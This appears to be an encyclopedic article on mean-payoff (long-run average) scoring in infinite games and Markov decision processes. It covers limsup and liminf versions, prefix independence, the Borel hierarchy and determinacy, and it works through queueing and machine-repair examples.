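# Mean-payoff functions in infinite games

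## Infinite games and the problem of scoring an endless play

A mean-payoff function assigns one number to an endless sequence of rewards, roughly the average reward per step over the long run. Game theorists, operations researchers and computer scientists use it to compare strategies in processes that have no last step. The American mathematician Dean Gillette introduced it to the theory of stochastic games in 1957, and it has since spread to repeated games in economics and games on graphs in computer science.

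A typical case is *access control* in rl-csuite, a test problem for programs that learn from rewards. Customers queue for a limited number of servers, and each has a priority of 1, 2, 4 or 8, all equally likely. At every time step the program is given the next customer's priority and accepts or rejects the customer. Accepting earns a reward equal to the priority but occupies a server, and rejecting earns nothing. Each busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step, and no customer can be accepted while all of them are busy. The process never stops. Operations researchers have studied such problems since at least the 1960s. Miller (1968), in *A Queueing Reward System with Several Customer Classes*, looked for the acceptance rule that maximises expected reward over an infinite planning horizon, and ran more than 500 simulations with five servers and ten classes of customer.

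Suppose that there is only one server. An operator who accepts everybody earns 3.75 per customer on average, and each customer occupies the server for an average of 1/0.06, or about 16.7, steps, so the operator earns about 0.23 per step. Another operator accepts only customers worth 8. One customer in four has that priority, so this operator turns away three customers on average before accepting one. Each cycle then takes about 19.7 steps on average and earns 8, or about 0.41 per step. The selective rule is clearly better, but if both operators go on forever, we can't tell this by comparing their totals, because both are infinite.

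### States, moves and plays

A state describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to what can happen next. In the server example, it consists of the number of busy servers and the priority of the customer at the head of the queue. A move is a choice open to a player in a state. Each step yields a reward and leads to a next state, which sometimes depends partly on chance.

Two players can share control of the play, as in a stochastic game. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* gives the general model. At each step, the play is in one of finitely many states, *i*. The first player chooses a move *k* and the second chooses a move *l*. The first player then receives a reward that depends on *i*, *k* and *l*, and the next state is *j* with a probability that depends on the same three variables. The game is called stochastic because the next state depends on chance.

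Several simpler models are special cases. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses at each state. If a single player makes all the choices, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision maker facing chance. The server problem is an example. In the games that computer scientists study most, there is often no chance. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, describe such a game as two players moving a token around a finite directed graph. Each vertex is a state, and its owner moves the token along one of the outgoing edges. The number on each edge is the reward. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move on.

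A play is one infinite run of a game, and its rewards form an infinite sequence r₁, r₂, r₃, … of numbers. A game with finitely many states and moves has only finitely many different rewards, so the sequence is bounded, but it may still be very irregular.

### Strategies and memory

A strategy fixes a player's move for every situation that could arise. In the most general case, the move may depend on the entire history of the play so far, so the player needs full memory. Three restricted kinds of strategy matter in what follows.

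- A finite-memory strategy keeps a summary of the past that can take only finitely many values. The player updates the summary after each step and chooses a move from the current state and the summary.
- A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. It may be randomised, for instance "in this state, accept with probability one half".
- A positional strategy is a stationary strategy without randomisation: one fixed choice at each state. The rule "accept only customers worth 8" is positional, because the customer's priority is part of the state.

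Bertrand and colleagues give a small example in which memory matters. A graph has one vertex and two loops, and a single player must use both loops infinitely often. A positional strategy takes the same loop forever and fails. Two memory values are enough, because the player can remember which loop came last and take the other one. Randomisation can replace memory here, since a player who tosses a fair coin at every step will, with probability 1, use both loops infinitely often.

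Some plans require infinite memory. Suppose the player takes the first loop once, the second loop twice, the first four times, the second eight times, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The player must then count up to larger and larger numbers. A deterministic strategy with finitely many memory values eventually returns to an earlier value and repeats the same cycle of loops from then on, so it cannot produce blocks that keep growing.

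The number of strategies to compare also depends on memory. With 20 states and three moves at each, a player has 3²⁰ positional strategies, about 3.5 billion. Since this number is finite, a best one must exist. There are infinitely many strategies with full memory, so we need a proof that a best one exists. Much of the theory of mean payoff consists of theorems about when a player can use only positional strategies without doing worse.

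### Zero-sum games and value

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single score is enough for both. Computer scientists usually call the player who wants a high score Max and the opponent, who wants a low score, Min.

Take any rule that turns a play into a number. For each of Max's strategies, consider the worst score that Min's replies can bring about. The best of these worst cases is the most that Max can guarantee. In symbols it is

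sup_σ inf_τ f(σ, τ),

where σ ranges over Max's strategies, τ over Min's, and f(σ, τ) is the score of the resulting play. If chance is involved, f(σ, τ) is the expected score. Min's side is the mirror image: inf_τ sup_σ f(σ, τ) is the lowest ceiling that Min can impose. The guarantee can never exceed the ceiling. When the two are equal, their common amount is the value of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows that the score Max can guarantee may differ from the lowest ceiling Min can impose. A win for Max scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the players may not randomise, every choice by Max loses to some reply, so Max can guarantee only −1. Likewise, Min cannot impose a ceiling below 1. If both may randomise, each can play each of the three moves with probability 1/3 and secure an expected score of 0, so the value is 0. Randomisation matters here because the players move at the same time.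 In turn-based games without chance, where both players see every move, the Borel determinacy theorem ensures that a value exists without randomisation for a very wide class of scoring rules, including all those in common use.

A game can have a value that no strategy reaches exactly. If Max names a positive whole number *n* and receives 1 − 1/*n*, the value is 1, because Max can get as close to 1 as desired, but no choice of *n* earns exactly 1. Definitions of value therefore usually require only that, for every ε > 0, Max has a strategy that guarantees at least the value minus ε, and Min has one that holds Max to at most the value plus ε. These strategies are called ε-optimal.

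### Why a plain sum fails

All of these definitions assume a rule for scoring a play, and in an endless game the choice of rule is not obvious. In a finite game, one can draw the tree of possible moves and write the payoffs at the ends of the branches, but the branches of an endless game have no ends. The natural substitute is to add up the rewards along the way.

Adding up the rewards works when the game is sure to stop. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced stochastic games in 1953, assumed a positive probability of termination at every step, whatever the players do. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* explains, the game then ends after finitely many steps with probability 1, and the expected total is finite. If the probability of stopping is at least *s* at each step, the expected number of steps is at most 1/*s*. If no reward exceeds *M* in absolute value, the expected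 total therefore lies between −*M*/*s* and *M*/*s*. With *s* = 0.05 and rewards of at most 8, it cannot exceed 160.

Without the stopping assumption, this bound no longer holds and the total may be infinite. The rewards 1, 1, 1, ... and 2, 2, 2, ... both add up to infinity, although the second is better at every step. The same problem arises with the two operators of the single server. An infinite total shows only that the accumulated reward grows without limit, not how fast it grows.

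The running totals may also have no limit. The rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, ... give a total of 1 after an odd number of steps and 0 after an even number, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. The swings can also grow without bound. If a player collects 1 once, then −1 three times, 1 six times, −1 twelve times, and so on, the running total passes through 1, −2, 4 and −8, and goes on to reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low numbers.

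Discounting and averaging are the two standard ways to fix this problem. Discounting multiplies each reward by a power of a factor β below 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum converges. Averaging divides the sum of the first *n* rewards by *n* and follows this average as *n* grows. With averaging, 1, 1, 1, ... scores 1, 2, 2, 2, ... scores 2, and 1, −1, 1, −1, ... scores 0. The selective operator scores 0.41 and the undiscriminating one scores 0.23.

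### Who uses the average

Operations researchers use the average to find which rule for managing queues, stocks or machines earns the most per unit of time, when the process will run for so long that the start hardly matters. Economists apply it to people or firms that meet repeatedly. *Infinitely Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the limit of the running averages as one way to define a player's utility from playing the same game forever. Computer scientists apply the average to reactive systems, which are programs that must keep responding to their environment without ever finishing. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean Payoff Games*, the number on each edge of a graph represents the consumption of some resource, such as energy. The system is one player and its environment the other, and the problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy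 that meets its target whatever the environment does. Mathematicians also reach the average from games that are long but finite. In *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs*, the value of an *n*-stage game is the highest mean payoff over *n* stages that the first player can guarantee. If these values approach a limit as *n* grows, the limit can represent the mean payoff of an infinitely long game.

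### Limsup and liminf

The running averages may have no limit either. Mathematicians describe such sequences with two numbers, the limit superior (limsup) and the limit inferior (liminf). These are the largest and smallest values that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however far along it one looks.

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has no limit because it alternates forever between 1 and 0. Its limsup is 1 and its liminf is 0.

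To find the limsup of a sequence, we delete the first *n* terms and take the smallest number that none of the remaining terms exceeds. As *n* grows, this upper bound can only fall or stay the same, since there are fewer terms to cover, and its limit is the limsup. For 1, 0, 1, 0, ... the bound is always 1, so the limsup is 1. The same procedure gives the liminf if we instead take the largest number that none of the remaining terms falls below, which here is always 0.

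Terms that occur only near the beginning do not affect the limsup. The sequence 100, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has limsup 1, because deleting the first term removes the 100. A sequence also need not reach its limsup. In 2, 0, 3/2, 0, 4/3, 0, 5/4, 0, ... every other term is above 1, but these terms approach 1, so the limsup is 1. If a sequence has a limit, the limsup and the liminf both equal it. Unlike a limit, they exist for every bounded sequence, so a scoring rule built on either assigns a number to every play of a finite game.

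A mean-payoff function takes the limsup of the running averages of the rewards, not of the rewards themselves. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., the running averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and so on. The averages after an even number of steps are exactly 1/2, and those after an odd number decrease towards 1/2, so the limsup and liminf of the averages are both 1/2, although the rewards have limsup 1 and liminf 0.

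If the player with two loops doubles the length of each block, and the first loop pays 1 and the second pays 0, the running averages rise during each block of ones and fall during each block of zeros. They never settle, so their limsup and liminf differ. In *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski allowed for this by scoring each player with the less favourable of the two. The player who pays loses the limsup, and the player who receives wins only the liminf.

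## The mean-payoff function and the choice between limsup and liminf

Take a play with rewards r = (r₁, r₂, r₃, ...) and write Aₙ(r) = (r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ)/n for its running average after *n* steps. The mean payoff of the play is

MP(r) = limsup Aₙ(r) as n → ∞,

and the liminf mean payoff is liminf Aₙ(r). Some authors prefer the lower version. In *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026), which deals with games among several players, each player receives the liminf.

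MP(r) ≥ c means that, for every ε > 0, the running average is above c − ε at infinitely many steps. A liminf mean payoff of at least c means that, for every ε > 0, the running average is above c − ε at every step from some point on. If the average is checked infinitely often, a player who chooses when to check can always pick steps where it is close to the limsup, while an opponent who chooses can always pick steps where it is close to the liminf.

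When all rewards lie between two numbers *m* and *M*, so do every running average and both scores. Without such bounds, a score can be infinite. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3, ... have running average (n + 1)/2 after n steps, which tends to infinity.

The limsup and liminf payoffs are equal on a play that ends in a repeating cycle. Suppose the play starts with *k* rewards that add up to *H* and then repeats a cycle of *p* rewards that add up to *G*. After *j* full cycles the running average is (H + jG)/(k + jp), which tends to G/p as *j* grows. Stopping in the middle of a cycle changes the sum by a bounded amount, which becomes negligible when divided by the growing number of rewards so far. Both payoffs therefore equal the average weight of the cycle, as *Computer aided synthesis* (2017) states. For example, if the rewards are −100, −100, and then 5, −1, 2 forever, the running average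 is 1.32 after 100 cycles and 1.93 after 1,000, and both payoffs are 2.

When both players use finite-memory strategies on a finite graph without chance or randomisation, the play eventually repeats a cycle, so the limsup and liminf mean payoffs are equal. They can differ on such a graph only if at least one player uses infinite memory.

### A stream whose averages never settle

In the standard example, a player switches between two loops and doubles the length of each block, so the rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on.

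| End of block | Steps so far | Ones so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 1/3 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

At the end of a block of 4ᵐ ones, the stream contains 1 + 4 + ... + 4ᵐ = (4ᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/3 ones among 2·4ᵐ − 1 steps, so the average tends to (4/3)/2 = 2/3. The next block adds 2·4ᵐ zeros, which brings the number of steps to 4ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 and the average to exactly 1/3. The average is monotone within each block, so its extremes occur at the ends of blocks. The mean payoff is therefore 2/3, and the liminf mean payoff is 1/3.

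If each block is *q* times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a limsup of q/(q + 1) and a liminf of 1/(q + 1). These are 3/4 and 1/4 for q = 3, and 0.99 and 0.01 for q = 99.

To reach 1 and 0, the ratio between consecutive block lengths has to grow. Let the *k*-th block have length k!, so the lengths are 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040, and so on. The seventh block consists of ones and ends at step 5,913 with an average of 0.874. The eighth consists of 40,320 zeros and brings the average down to 0.112. The earlier blocks together become a smaller and smaller fraction of the current one, so the average at the end of each block approaches 1 for blocks of ones and 0 for blocks of zeros. The mean payoff is therefore 1 and the liminf mean payoff is 0, which is the largest possible gap for rewards between 0 and 1.

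### What leaves the score unchanged

Both versions are prefix-independent. To see why, remove the first *k* rewards, whose sum is S. The average of the remaining rewards up to step *n* is

(n·Aₙ(r) − S)/(n − k) = (n/(n − k))·Aₙ(r) − S/(n − k).

As *n* grows, the factor n/(n − k) tends to 1 and the last term tends to 0, so the shortened play has the same limsup and liminf as the original. Altering the first *k* rewards also leaves both values unchanged, because the two plays are identical once those rewards are removed.

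A finite loss therefore does not affect the mean payoff. A play that loses 1,000 at each of its first 1,000 steps and then earns 1 forever has a mean payoff of 1, although its running average is still slightly negative after a million steps. For the same reason, a player who starts earning after a million idle steps gets the same mean payoff as one who starts at once.

Infinitely many losses can have no effect on the mean payoff if they are rare enough. Suppose the reward is −1,000 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, ... and 1 at all other steps. About √n of the first *n* steps are losses, so the running average is about 1 − 1,001/√n. This tends to 1, so the mean payoff is 1 even though the losses add up to infinity.

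The mean payoff does not reflect variation in the rewards either: the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and the constant reward 1/2 have the same mean payoff. The limsup and the liminf of the rewards themselves do distinguish these two sequences. Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, contrasts these two functions, which measure peak and worst performance, with the mean payoff, which measures average performance. The mean payoff also does not distinguish a play that earns 5 once and then nothing from a play that never earns anything. *Quantitative games with interval objectives* (2014) uses the total sum as a refinement that separates such plays.

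A single move can have permanent consequences even though its own reward does not affect the mean payoff. Flesch and Solan (2022) point out in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* that one move can lead into an unfavourable state and restrict everything the player can achieve afterwards.

Prefix independence, which Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014) also call shift-invariance, is slightly stronger than tail-measurability, which requires only that changing finitely many entries leaves the score the same. They compare the two in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*. For example, the function that scores 1 if the entries at even positions are eventually constant, and 0 otherwise, is tail-measurable. It is not prefix-independent, because deleting a single entry moves the entries at odd positions into even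 positions and may turn a 1 into a 0. The mean payoff stays the same whether finitely many entries are changed or deleted.

### Scaling, negating and adding rewards

Multiplying every reward by a number *a* ≥ 0 and then adding *b* does the same to every running average, so MP(*a*·*r* + *b*) = *a*·MP(*r*) + *b*. Scaling the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant therefore never changes which of two plays scores higher. We can also turn the question "is the score at least *c*?" into "is it at least 0?" by subtracting *c* from every reward.

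A negative factor turns the order upside down. The running averages of −r are the running averages of *r* with the sign changed. If a sequence keeps coming close to 2/3 and 1/3 and to nothing beyond them, its negative keeps coming close to −2/3 and −1/3, and the largest of these is −1/3. In general,

limsup Aₙ(−r) = −liminf Aₙ(r).

By this duality, if one player in a zero-sum game is scored by the limsup, the opponent is scored by the liminf. Suppose Max receives each reward, Min pays it, and Max's score is the limsup of the running averages. On the doubling-block stream, Max scores 2/3 and Min scores −2/3. Min's running averages swing between −2/3 and −1/3, so −2/3 is their liminf.

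Giving both players the same version breaks the zero-sum property. With the limsup for both, Max would get 2/3 and Min −1/3, which add up to 1/3. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, whose rule amounts to the liminf for both, noted that their infinite game is not zero-sum as defined. In the same stream, the payer loses 2/3 and the receiver wins only 1/3. They still proved that on a finite graph there is one number *v* such that the payer can limit the loss to *v* and the receiver can secure at least *v*. Both players can guarantee *v* under the version that is worse for them, so the value of the game is *v* under either version. When a game is not zero-sum from the start, each player's score needs its own choice of limsup or liminf.

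Adding two reward streams gives only an inequality:

MP(x + y) ≤ MP(x) + MP(y).

For any ε > 0, the running averages of *x* eventually stay below MP(x) + ε and those of *y* below MP(y) + ε, so those of the sum eventually stay below MP(x) + MP(y) + 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, MP(x + y) ≤ MP(x) + MP(y). The inequality can be strict because the running averages of the two streams may peak at different times. If *x* is the doubling-block stream and *y* is its complement, with 0s and 1s swapped, each has a mean payoff of 2/3, but their sum is the constant stream 1, whose mean payoff is 1 rather than 4/3. Equality holds if the running averages of either stream converge. For the liminf, duality reverses the inequality. The gap between the two sides matters most when a player collects several rewards at once, as in *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean Payoff Games*, because under the limsup the player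 can raise the running average of each reward at a different time.

Gimbert uses a related property called submixing. A score is submixing if, whenever two streams *u* and *v* are cut into finite pieces and interleaved, the score of the resulting stream is at most the larger of the scores of *u* and *v*. The mean payoff MP has this property because the running average of the interleaved stream is always a weighted average of the averages of the parts of *u* and *v* used so far, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Gimbert proved that any prefix-independent and submixing score has optimal positional strategies when a single player faces chance in a finite game.

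The liminf version is not submixing. The doubling-block stream and its complement each have a liminf mean payoff of 1/3. Shuffling them one reward at a time gives a stream in which every pair of rewards contains one 1 and one 0, so its averages converge to 1/2. A player can therefore do better by mixing the two plays than by following either one alone.

### Infinite graphs, where the choice decides the winner

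On graphs with infinitely many vertices or edges, the choice between limsup and liminf can decide who wins. In *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024) analyse a game in which Max has to match Min's number. In each round, Min picks a whole number *i*, which gives a reward of −i, and then Max picks a whole number *j*, which gives a reward of +j.

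Suppose Max needs a score of at least 0. With the limsup, Max wins by always answering with *j* = *i*, because the total is then 0 after every round and the running average is 0 infinitely often. With the liminf, Max loses, because Min can push the average below −1 in every round, whatever Max does. If the total after *n* steps is *T*, Min picks a number larger than *T* + *n* + 1, and the average falls below −1 on the next step.

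Max's winning strategy needs infinite memory, since *i* can be any number. With finite memory, Max has only finitely many replies, the largest being some *K*. If Min picks *K* + 2 every time, the total falls by at least 2 in each two-step round, so the limsup is at most −1.

Bose and colleagues show that finite memory also fails when each vertex has finitely many outgoing edges and all rewards are −1, 0 or 1, by replacing the large numbers with long chains of edges. In such graphs, however, a player who needs a limsup of at least 0 can manage with a step counter, which records only how many steps have passed. The proof divides the play into longer and longer phases, and the player uses the counter to tell which phase has begun. In phase *m*, the player can raise the running average to at least −1/m at some moment. A step counter does not help in the original number game, because Min can name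 an arbitrarily large number in a single step.

It also matters whether the inequality is strict. In *Positionality of mean-payoff games on infinite graphs*, Ohlmann (2023) compares four targets for a player who wants a low mean payoff, where either the limsup or the liminf must be either below 0 or at most 0. A positional strategy is always enough only when the target is a limsup below 0. The other three targets can require memory even when no vertex has more than two outgoing edges. The proof starts from a graph in which every path has a limsup below 0. Ohlmann shows that such a graph contains a vertex from which the running totals of all paths stay below a single line with negative slope. From there, the distance to the line at each vertex is enough to guide the player. By duality, the same result holds for a player who wants a liminf above 0.

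Some infinite graphs have a finite description, such as those of pushdown games. A pushdown game is played on a finite graph with a stack that can grow without limit, as in a program whose subroutines call one another. *Mean-Payoff Pushdown Games* (2012) gives an example in which the limsup and liminf versions differ. The two versions agree if the player is limited to modular strategies, which ignore how a subroutine came to be called, or if the opponent makes all the moves.

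### Expected scores

With chance moves, a pair of strategies produces a probability distribution over plays. We can then combine the average over chance with the average over time in two ways. We can score each play and take the expected score, or compute the expected running average for each *n* and take the limsup as *n* goes to infinity.

Suppose a fair coin, tossed once at the start, selects either the doubling-block stream or its complement. At every step one stream pays 1 and the other pays 0, so the expected reward is always 1/2. The expected running averages, and their limsup, are therefore also 1/2. But the running averages of each stream have limsup 2/3 and liminf 1/3, so the expected limsup is 2/3 and the expected liminf is 1/3.

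*Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) gives a shorter example for single rewards, where the coin selects 0, 1, 0, 1, ... or 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The expected reward is again 1/2 at every step, while each stream has limsup 1. The running averages of both streams converge to 1/2, so we need growing blocks to show a difference for running averages.

For bounded rewards the four quantities always come in the same order:

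E[liminf Aₙ] ≤ liminf E[Aₙ] ≤ limsup E[Aₙ] ≤ E[limsup Aₙ].

The outer inequalities follow from Fatou's lemma, a standard result on exchanging limits and expectations. For the coin, the four numbers are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3.

The gaps can be much larger. Venel and Ziliotto (2015), in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a decision maker who can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step. One strategy is to make a new random choice only at steps 1, 3, 15, 255, 65,535, and so on, and repeat it in between. If each random choice picks 0 with probability 0.05, the expected reward is 0.95 at every step, so the strategy looks nearly optimal over any finite horizon.

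However, the decision maker chooses 0 infinitely often with probability 1. If they choose 0 at step 255, the average at step 65,534 is at most 254/65,534 (below 0.004), and later blocks of zeros push it lower. Blocks of ones also recur forever and bring the average back towards 1. The expected liminf is therefore 0 and the expected limsup is 1, while the expected running averages are 0.95.

Venel and Ziliotto use the expected liminf as their criterion. A strategy with a high expected liminf cannot have an average payoff that keeps dropping to low levels, and by Fatou's lemma it also does well over every sufficiently long finite horizon. They prove that, in a broad class of problems with one decision maker, for every ε > 0 there is a strategy without randomisation whose expected liminf is within ε of the limit of the best *n*-step averages. This class includes problems with finitely many states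 that the decision maker cannot observe directly. For two players, Mertens and Neyman's theorem, which underlies *Stochastic Limit-Average Games are in EXPTIME* (2008), implies that the limsup and liminf versions of every finite stochastic game have the same value.

### Finite observation and the Borel hierarchy

A finite prefix of a play does not determine its mean payoff. If the rewards are zeros and ones, every mean payoff from 0 to 1 is still possible after a billion rewards of 1. For example, the play has mean payoff 0 if all later rewards are 0.

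The mean payoff is a discontinuous function. Streams that begin with *k* ones and continue with zeros agree with the all-ones stream for longer as *k* grows, but they all have mean payoff 0, while the all-ones stream has mean payoff 1. A discounted payoff is continuous. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first *n* rewards determine it to within βⁿ, where β is the discount factor. For β = 0.99 and *n* = 1,000, this bound is about 0.00004.

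The Borel hierarchy describes how far a set of plays is from being finitely observable. A set of plays is open if every play in it has a finite initial part that guarantees membership, however the play continues. For example, the set of plays in which a reward of 1 occurs at some point is open. The complement of an open set is closed. The second level consists of countable intersections of open sets, written Π⁰₂, and countable unions of closed sets, written Σ⁰₂. The third level consists of countable intersections of Σ⁰₂ sets, written Π⁰₃, and countable unions of Π⁰₂ sets, written Σ⁰₃, and so on. A set that appears at any level is a Borel set.

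The condition MP(r) ≥ c is at the second level. It holds exactly when

for every m ≥ 1 and every N ≥ 1, there is an n ≥ N with Aₙ(r) > c − 1/m.

For fixed *m* and *N*, a finite prefix of a play is enough to confirm that such an *n* exists, so the plays for which one exists form an open set. The condition must hold for all of the countably many pairs (*m*, *N*), so the plays that satisfy it form a countable intersection of open sets.

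For the liminf, the quantifiers come in a different order:

for every m ≥ 1, there is an N ≥ 1 such that Aₙ(r) ≥ c − 1/m for all n ≥ N.

With *m* and *N* fixed, a finite prefix of a play can violate the last part but never guarantee it, so the plays that satisfy it form a closed set. The quantifier "there is an *N*" gives a countable union of closed sets, and "for every *m*" gives a countable intersection of such unions, so the condition is in Π⁰₃. The results for strict thresholds follow by taking complements and using duality.

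| Condition | Level |
|---|---|
| limsup ≥ c | Π⁰₂ |
| limsup > c | Σ⁰₃ |
| liminf ≥ c | Π⁰₃ |
| liminf > c | Σ⁰₂ |

To prove that a condition written with three quantifiers needs all three, we can translate into it a set that is known to need them. One such set contains the sequences of natural numbers c₀, c₁, c₂, ... in which each number occurs only finitely often. Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove (2024) use this set in *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective* to classify the condition that the running total of the rewards tends to infinity. They turn each sequence into the rewards c₁ − c₀, c₂ − c₁, and so on. The first *k* rewards add up to c_k − c₀, which tends to infinity exactly when each number occurs only finitely often in the sequence.

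A similar translation works for the liminf. For each number c_j in turn, it writes ones, at least one of them, until the running average is at least 1 − 1/2ʲ, and then zeros until the average is at most 1 − 1/(c_j + 2). If some number *d* occurs infinitely often, the average drops to 1 − 1/(d + 2) or lower infinitely often, so the liminf is below 1. If every number occurs only finitely often, the numbers c_j tend to infinity, the dips below 1 shrink to zero, and the liminf is 1. Each part of the output depends on only finitely many of the numbers, so the translation is continuous. If "liminf at least 1" were a second-level condition, the original set would therefore be at the second level too, and it is not.

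*A survey of stochastic games with limsup and liminf objectives* places the maximum and minimum of the rewards at level 1, their limsup and liminf at level 2, and their long-run average at level 3. The long-run average is one level above the limsup and liminf because it averages the rewards.

### Why a value exists

All four conditions are Borel, which guarantees that mean-payoff games have a value. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that, in a turn-based game without chance, one player has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning plays is open or closed. Donald Martin extended this to all Borel sets in 1975. Some restriction on the set is necessary, because the axiom of choice implies that there are sets for which neither player has a winning strategy.

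Martin's theorem applies to games that are won or lost, but we can use it for scores by setting a threshold. Let *v* be the supremum of the numbers *c* for which Max has a strategy that ensures MP ≥ c. If *c* is greater than *v*, Max has no such strategy, so by the theorem Min has one that ensures MP < c. Max can guarantee any amount below *v*, and Min can hold Max below any amount above *v*, so *v* is the value. The same argument gives a value for the liminf version, but the two values can differ. In the number-matching game, Max can make the limsup infinite and Min can make the liminf minus infinity.

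If a player observes only part of the play, the natural winning condition quantifies over all plays compatible with the observations, and there may be uncountably many. Such a condition can define a set that is not Borel, and determinacy may then require axioms beyond the usual ones of set theory. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (2013) rules this out for the liminf version by showing that the resulting sets are still Borel, one level further up, in Σ⁰₄.

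In 1998 Martin proved a second theorem, for games with chance. Gimbert and Kelmendi state it for finite turn-based games: every game with a bounded Borel score has a value, defined by expected scores. Ashok Maitra and William Sudderth extended the result to stochastic games in which both players move at once. Like Martin's earlier theorem, the result establishes that ε-optimal strategies exist without describing them, and these strategies may depend on the whole history of the play.

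Flesch and Solan show that, when the payoff is prefix independent, the value of the rest of the game after any history depends only on the current state. An ε-optimal strategy only has to come within ε of the value from the start, so after a mistake by the opponent it may still secure only about the original value when much more is available. Gimbert and Kelmendi prove that both players also have strategies that remain ε-optimal after every finite play. In their construction, whenever the history has left the current strategy too weak, the player discards that history and restarts the strategy from the current state. They show that, with probability 1, the player restarts only finitely many times.

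## Long-run average reward for a single decision maker

In a Markov decision process, the model with one player and chance, each state *s* offers a finite set of actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* earns a reward r(s, a), and the process then moves to state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a). The usual term for a strategy in this setting is "policy".

According to the technical report *Markov-Renewal Programming*, Richard Bellman first formulated these processes and Ronald Howard developed them extensively, notably in his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), Blackwell studied a decision maker who observes the state once a day, chooses an action and discounts later income by a factor β. He found the undiscounted case, β = 1, substantially harder than β < 1. Howard maximised the average income per step in the undiscounted case.

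Derman (1966), in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes*, gave a definition that covers every policy, including those with memory and randomisation. He took the expected average cost over the first *n* steps and let *n* grow, using the limsup if there is no limit. By duality, this amounts to the liminf of the rewards, so Derman's criterion is the cautious one for the player. If a finite process follows a positional policy, the expected averages always converge. Their limit is the gain of the policy:

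g(s) = lim (1/n)·E[r₁ + r₂ + ... + rₙ] as n → ∞, starting from state s.

### A machine that breaks down

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. A working machine earns 10 per step and breaks with probability 0.2. When it is broken, the owner chooses between two kinds of repair. Slow repair costs 2 per step and succeeds with probability 0.5 at each step. Fast repair costs 8 and always succeeds in one step.

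The owner has two positional policies, slow repair and fast repair. Under both, the machine works for 1/0.2 = 5 steps on average between repairs and earns 50. Slow repair takes 2 steps on average and costs 4, so a cycle earns 46 in 7 steps, a gain of 46/7, or about 6.57. With fast repair, a cycle earns 42 in 6 steps, a gain of 7.

Fast repair is better even though it costs twice as much per breakdown, because it gets the machine back to work one step sooner on average. It stays better at any price below about 10.57. An owner who looked only at the next reward would choose slow repair, which gives −2 instead of −8.

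### Gain and bias

The gain is the same whether the machine starts out working or broken, but the starting state matters over a limited number of steps. The table gives the largest expected total the owner can earn.

| Steps left | Starting with a working machine | Starting with a broken machine | Difference | Best repair now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | −12 | slow |
| 2 | 17.6 | 2 | −15.6 | either |
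| 3 | 24.48 | 9.6 | −14.88 | fast |
| 4 | 31.50 | 16.48 | −15.02 | fast |
| 5 | 38.50 | 23.50 | −15.00 | fast |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. For instance, with three steps left and a working machine, the owner earns 10 now, and the machine then has an 80% chance of still working and a 20% chance of being broken with two steps left. The expected total is 10 + 0.8 × 17.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 24.48. Operations researchers call this procedure value iteration.

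Each additional step adds about 7, and the difference between the two starting states settles at −15. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, describes the same pattern for a fixed policy, where the expected total from state *i* over a long time *t* is v_i + g·t. Here *g* is the gain, and v_i depends on the starting state. Later authors call v_i the bias and write it h(s). *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains the bias as the difference in transient reward between starting states, measured relative to the long-run rate. For the machine, the difference of 15 is the repair cost of 8 plus the 7 that the owner would have earned on average in the lost step.

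To obtain an equation for *g* and *h*, we replace the best total with *n* steps left by n·g + h(s) in the rule for value iteration. The terms that contain *n* cancel, leaving the optimality equation:

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With g = 7, h(working) = 0 and h(broken) = −15, the machine satisfies it in both states:

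- Working: 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−15) = 7, which equals g + h(working).
- Broken: slow repair gives −2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−15) = −9.5, and fast repair gives −8 + 0 = −8. The larger number, −8, equals g + h(broken) = 7 − 15.

Adding the same constant to every h(s) changes both sides equally, so we can set one of the biases to 0. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, instead fix the constant by defining the bias as the limit, as β tends to 1, of the best discounted sum from *s* minus g/(1 − β). For the machine, this gives biases of 2.5 and −12.5, still 15 apart.

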